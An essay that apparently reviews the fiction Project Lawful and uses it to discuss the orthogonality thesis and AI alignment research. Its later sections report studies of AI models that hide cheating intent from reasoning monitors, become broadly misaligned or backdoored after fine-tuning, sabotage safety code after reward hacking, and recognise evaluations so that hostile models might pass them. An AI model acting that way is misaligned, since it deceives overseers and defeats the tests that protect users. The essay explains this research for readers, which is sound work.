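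L Rudolf L had explained that Yudkowsky wants a theory of choice that works for any set of goals. Another commenter there raised a more serious objection, that this way of thinking removes decisions from their context and hides the assumptions behind repugnant conclusions. Such a theory does have to ignore whether the goals are good, but its user may then forget to ask that question separately, as Keltham forgot to when he negotiated his royalties.

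Later reviews were also mixed. An entry in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* calls the story a game of Dungeons & Dragons, a maths textbook, a love story and a remake of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly grows up on a television set and escapes by sailing until his boat hits the painted sky. A test that simple would have helped Keltham detect Cheliax's deception. In December 2025 another Goodreads reviewer praised the characters' mostly coherent motives, but thought the book was too long and poorly written sentence by sentence.

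L Rudolf L revisited his review about a year after publishing it. He still considered Yudkowsky the most important philosopher of the century so far, but he compared Yudkowsky's system to a theory in macroeconomics rather than physics, one that sometimes makes good predictions.

### Can a story teach anything about AI?

One reader argued that L Rudolf L had missed how much of what happens to the characters is about AI, and that the story teaches more through their experiences than through Keltham's lectures. Many readers get a feeling for corrigibility from the story before they meet a technical definition. Rugatonn's priests, who scheme to obey better, make the difficulty of corrigibility easy to remember.

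The reader's other example was that rewarding a mind for having nice, readable thoughts makes them less informative. Chelish officials punish any heretical thoughts they can read, so their subjects learn not to think heresy in a readable form. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers could similarly penalise reasoning that looks bad. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its written reasoning.

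A reader who had learned this from Cheliax would have guessed the result correctly. But the experiment is the reason to believe it, and no one could have learned from the story how much pressure is too much.

L Rudolf L agreed that the story conveys Yudkowsky's outlook well, but saw a problem in that because authors write worlds that work the way they think the real world does, so it isn't surprising when their ideas succeed there. He thought the arrangement of the gods was finely tuned to make corrigibility and Yudkowsky's decision theory matter.

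Changing a few details shows what he means. If Asmodeus could speak to Rugatonn whenever he liked, she would ask him what he wanted, and her rare skill would be worth very little. If the gods couldn't verify what Keltham preferred, they might take his willingness to destroy creation for a bluff, and Hell might still be open. The authors chose these conditions, and somebody who wanted to show that evil always defeats itself could write an equally long book in which Abrogail's officials murder each other early on.

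Yudkowsky himself gave the same warning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he pointed out that a story is never a sample of what happens, because the author chose every event in it.

The collaboration provides a small safeguard, because lintamande wrote most of the Chelish characters and Yudkowsky couldn't decide alone how Cheliax would respond to Keltham. Herboso noticed that in this kind of writing one author often looks for weak points in what the other proposes. But Yudkowsky and lintamande chose to write together and may well have shared assumptions that neither thought to question.

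A story can still show that a combination of traits is conceivable. Asmodeus is a detailed counterexample to the claim that a cruel ruler couldn't also be patient, honest about contracts and good at planning, and a critic who makes that claim has to point to where the description breaks down. The story doesn't prove that these traits are compatible, since a long book can contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't show how common such rulers are.

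Stories are also good at exposing assumptions that readers didn't know they were making. Many people who hear that Asmodeus always keeps his agreements begin to expect some fairness from him. When a devil then keeps the exact words of a contract and ruins the other party, readers have to separate keeping agreements from being fair. The lesson doesn't depend on Golarion being realistic, because the mistake was in the reader's reasoning.

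### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Like a story, it only concerns what could exist. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a member of the effective altruism movement, which funds and promotes much work on AI risk, accused the thesis's defenders of forgetting this. If intelligence and goals were almost unrelated, a new AI would be very unlikely to have goals compatible with human survival, because so few possible goals are.

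He tried to find out how common the confusion was. In one poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But in a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny and the wording obviously mattered, but the results suggest that people who used the term often weren't sure what it meant.

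Defenders have two replies. Some accept the distinction and say the thesis was never meant to prove that AI will be dangerous, which takes several further arguments about how people build AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason.

Miles's question would be decisive if developers picked minds at random, but they are aiming at the target, which is a reason to expect better results than chance. How much better depends on their methods, so the number of possible minds can't settle it. A beginner at archery is far more likely to hit the target than someone who shoots in a random direction, but may still miss most of the time.

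### Does reasoning improve values?

Some critics think a very intelligent mind would notice that its goals were bad. One of them set out the argument in 2023, starting from the belief that there are objective moral facts, to which he gave odds of about 85%:

1. A sufficiently intelligent mind gets good at reasoning in general, including about abstract subjects such as mathematics.
2. It would therefore discover the moral facts too, such as that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.
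3. A fully rational mind pursues what it sees is worth pursuing.
4. So it would give up paperclips.

He wasn't certain of this. It left him about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis, and he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 8%.

He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that an AI would master human moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson wrote, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He added that most of the professors who became Nazis were mediocre, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Like Fuller's evidence, the example of the professors is about humans, who usually start with some concern for others that reflection can strengthen. Reflection might have nothing to strengthen in a mind without that concern.

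The best reply came from someone who also believes in objective moral facts. He distinguished reasoning consistently from responding to what really matters. He compared beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together very well. He thought careful reasoning pulls a mind towards the nearest centre, but nothing marks the true one, so a mind that starts in the wrong place may never reach it. The critic answered that reasoning can also grasp new truths directly. By then they were disagreeing about what reasoning is, and making a mind in the story more intelligent wouldn't settle that.

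Project Lawful has examples for both sides. Once Carissa and Ione could think honestly, both moved away from Asmodeanism, and Ione soon became Good. Asmodeus is far more intelligent and has had ages to think, yet he still wants tyranny. On the web picture, the two women had started near a better centre, but fear had kept them away from it.

A more recent critique, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, makes a narrower claim. It starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone don't tell anybody what ought to be done. It accepts that this strongly supports orthogonality about a mind's final goal, but argues that the support is much weaker for how the mind pursues that goal. A mind that needs other people's cooperation may have to behave well whatever its final goal is.

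A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives an example that makes this plausible. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Over ten rounds against someone who cooperates until betrayed, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, and one who betrays from the start earns 14. If that game were the whole world, successful players would all come to value cooperation.

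But the reward depends on having a partner who can retaliate, so Asmodeus has a reason to deal honestly with Abadar and no reason to be kind to a soul he already owns.

Another commenter in that discussion thought that some goals are too complicated for a simple mind to represent, and that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead." Bostrom had already allowed for that exception, so it limits the thesis but doesn't refute it.

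### Jessica Taylor's middle position

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed a position between the two sides. One side holds that a mind's goals are independent of its intelligence, and the other that all minds come to want the same things as they grow more intelligent. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change what a mind values, but different minds needn't end up with the same values. She calls this relationship oblique because a graph of it would fall between lines at right angles (independence) and a single diagonal line (convergence).

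Taylor argues that nobody can cleanly separate a mind's values from its beliefs by watching what it does. Suppose one farmer thinks a flood has a 10% chance of destroying his barn and values the barn at £1,000. His neighbour thinks the chance is 20% but values his own barn at £500. Both expect to lose £100 on average, so both will pay up to £100 for complete protection. An observer could attribute either set of beliefs and values to either farmer and predict the same purchase. Everyone agrees that beliefs should change as a mind learns, so Taylor doubts that values are a separate part that learning never changes.

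A defender can answer that two things may be distinct even if behaviour doesn't reveal which is which. The farmers' neighbours could ask them how likely they think a flood is. Taylor acknowledges this kind of objection and considers the argument one of her weaker ones.

Her argument about concepts is harder to answer. People state goals using ideas about what exists, and more intelligent minds revise those ideas. "Paperclip" is a natural category in an office but not in fundamental physics. As its picture of the world changes, a mind that wants paperclips has to keep deciding what counts as a paperclip, and its original goal may not settle the question. Asmodeus would have the same trouble with "tyranny" if he discovered that some of his subjects were barely conscious.

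One defender replied to this kind of argument by asking people to imagine sincerely trying to keep making diamonds as they grew more intelligent. They would disagree about hard cases, such as whether a diamond with one wrong atom still counts, but any of them would still fill the universe with something very like diamonds. That seems right for the extreme conclusions people draw from either side. A mind can come to understand its goal differently and still want something that nobody else wants.

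Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are almost diagonal, perhaps three degrees off, though she admitted she wasn't sure what that number measures. She doesn't think this makes advanced AI safe, because the values that minds nearly converge on might be ones humans would hate.

### The argument over selection in 2026

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that intelligent minds needn't share human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect a self-improving mind to keep a trivial goal it picked up in training.

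His reason is competition. A mind devoted to paperclips has to keep translating its goal into each new understanding of physics and resist changes that would make it more capable but less devoted. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has to do neither. He argues that over time, the minds that survive will be those that want to become more intelligent. He draws on the philosopher Nick Land, and he doesn't claim that such minds would be kind to people.

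A small handicap can matter a lot if it lasts. Suppose two agents start out equal, and each year the one that wants paperclips falls another 1% behind because of its goal. After 500 years, it would be less than 1/150 the size of its rival (0.99^500).

The calculation assumes that the rival is still there. If the first agent takes control of everything in its second year, it can keep its handicap indefinitely. lumpenspace regards this as the most important objection to his view. He answers that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, watch its own descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee, and that intelligence helps with all of these. That seems true, but a ruler can use its intelligence for those jobs without valuing it for its own sake. It would need only enough intelligence to do them, and no rival would be left to take advantage if it wasted the rest.

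Readers also questioned whether competition would favour intelligence. One pointed out that ants are extremely successful without being very intelligent, and suggested that a world where copying is fast and easy might favour huge numbers of simple agents. Another thought the winner might be something like a swarm of locusts, which spreads quickly and uses up whatever it finds.

Defenders of the thesis mostly said that he had attacked a claim they didn't hold. One said it was trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others, and that even the strong form of the thesis is only about what someone could build if they understood intelligence deeply and had no competitors to worry about.

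Another reader objected to lumpenspace's remark that a mind able to conquer the world would surely notice that its goal was an accident of training. This reader expected Yudkowsky to reply that the mind would notice but wouldn't care, just as people still love their children even though they know that love came from evolution.

The defenders have the stronger argument about what the thesis means. But lumpenspace was trying to work out what goals advanced AI will actually have. That question matters more in practice, and no one can answer it from a thesis about all possible minds. He also listed findings that would change his mind. One was that models keep exactly the goals their training aimed at as they become more capable and their understanding of the world changes.

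### What happened when researchers trained a model to do harm

Experiments on real models have made part of this dispute more concrete. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

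On eight questions the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi leaders and others recommended that AI enslave humanity, though nothing in the training examples had mentioned these subjects. Because the researchers chose the questions, the 20% figure doesn't show how often users would get such answers in ordinary conversation.

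Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the flawed code wasn't enough by itself. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. The researchers also trained a version that gave bad answers only when a trigger appeared in the question, and otherwise seemed normal.

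Several groups followed this up. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad advice about medicine, money and dangerous sports. They found the effect even in very small models, and at rates of up to 40% in larger ones. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity in the affected models that was also strong when a model read the words of morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

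MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, then showed that the harmful examples needn't be so artificial. At Anthropic, they let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks like those the company uses in training. It then sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of their tests. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. In January 2026, Betley's group published a fuller version of the original work in *Nature* and reported rates of misaligned answers as high as 50% in some models.

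Cheliax relied on a similar theory of corruption in its temple schools and in its plans for Keltham. The experiments suggest that, for a language model, what an act implies about the one who performs it can matter more than the act itself. They don't show that Cheliax's approach would work on a person.

The results mildly support the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligent minds with bad goals can exist. The retrained models could still write fluently and answer questions, so whatever ability they had did not keep their behaviour good. But few of the critics deny the weak form.

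According to the strong form, a mind with an odd goal needn't be harder to design or less efficient. The experiments can't refute that, because they test only one way of training models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They do show that this method can't easily change one disposition without changing others. Taylor's picture, in which a mind doesn't divide neatly into separate components, describes these models better than a picture of intelligence with a goal attached.

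The evidence counts most strongly against the claim that values are statistically unrelated to everything else about a mind. If that were true, training a model to write bad code would not have changed its answers about Nazis. Instead, several dispositions changed at once. The models behaved more like villains in novels than like indifferent makers of paperclips, probably because they had learned from human writing which kinds of wickedness go together. This gives some support to critics who expect AI to inherit human values, but human writing contains villains like Abrogail as well as paladins, and the models had evidently learned about both.

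It also bears on a hope expressed by a commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* that values people approve of might go along with good performance. If AI improved slowly and couldn't deceive anyone, developers would delete the models that misbehaved, and the survivors would tend to be friendly. Suppose half of 100 models are hostile and a test catches 80% of the hostile ones. The developers keep 50 friendly models and 10 hostile ones, so a sixth of the survivors are hostile. If the hostile models recognise the test and behave well during it, the developers keep all 100 models, half of them hostile.

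A model being tested is in much the same position as Keltham in the fortress, because the people who staged the scene also control nearly all the evidence about whether it is real. The testers' motives are usually better than Cheliax's, since they want to find out whether the model is safe before people rely on it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and tasks from 61 sources. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given a random test and a random real conversation, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated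 auditor. Keltham told his hosts about many of his suspicions, but a model may not mention its own, and the 13% figure leaves those out.
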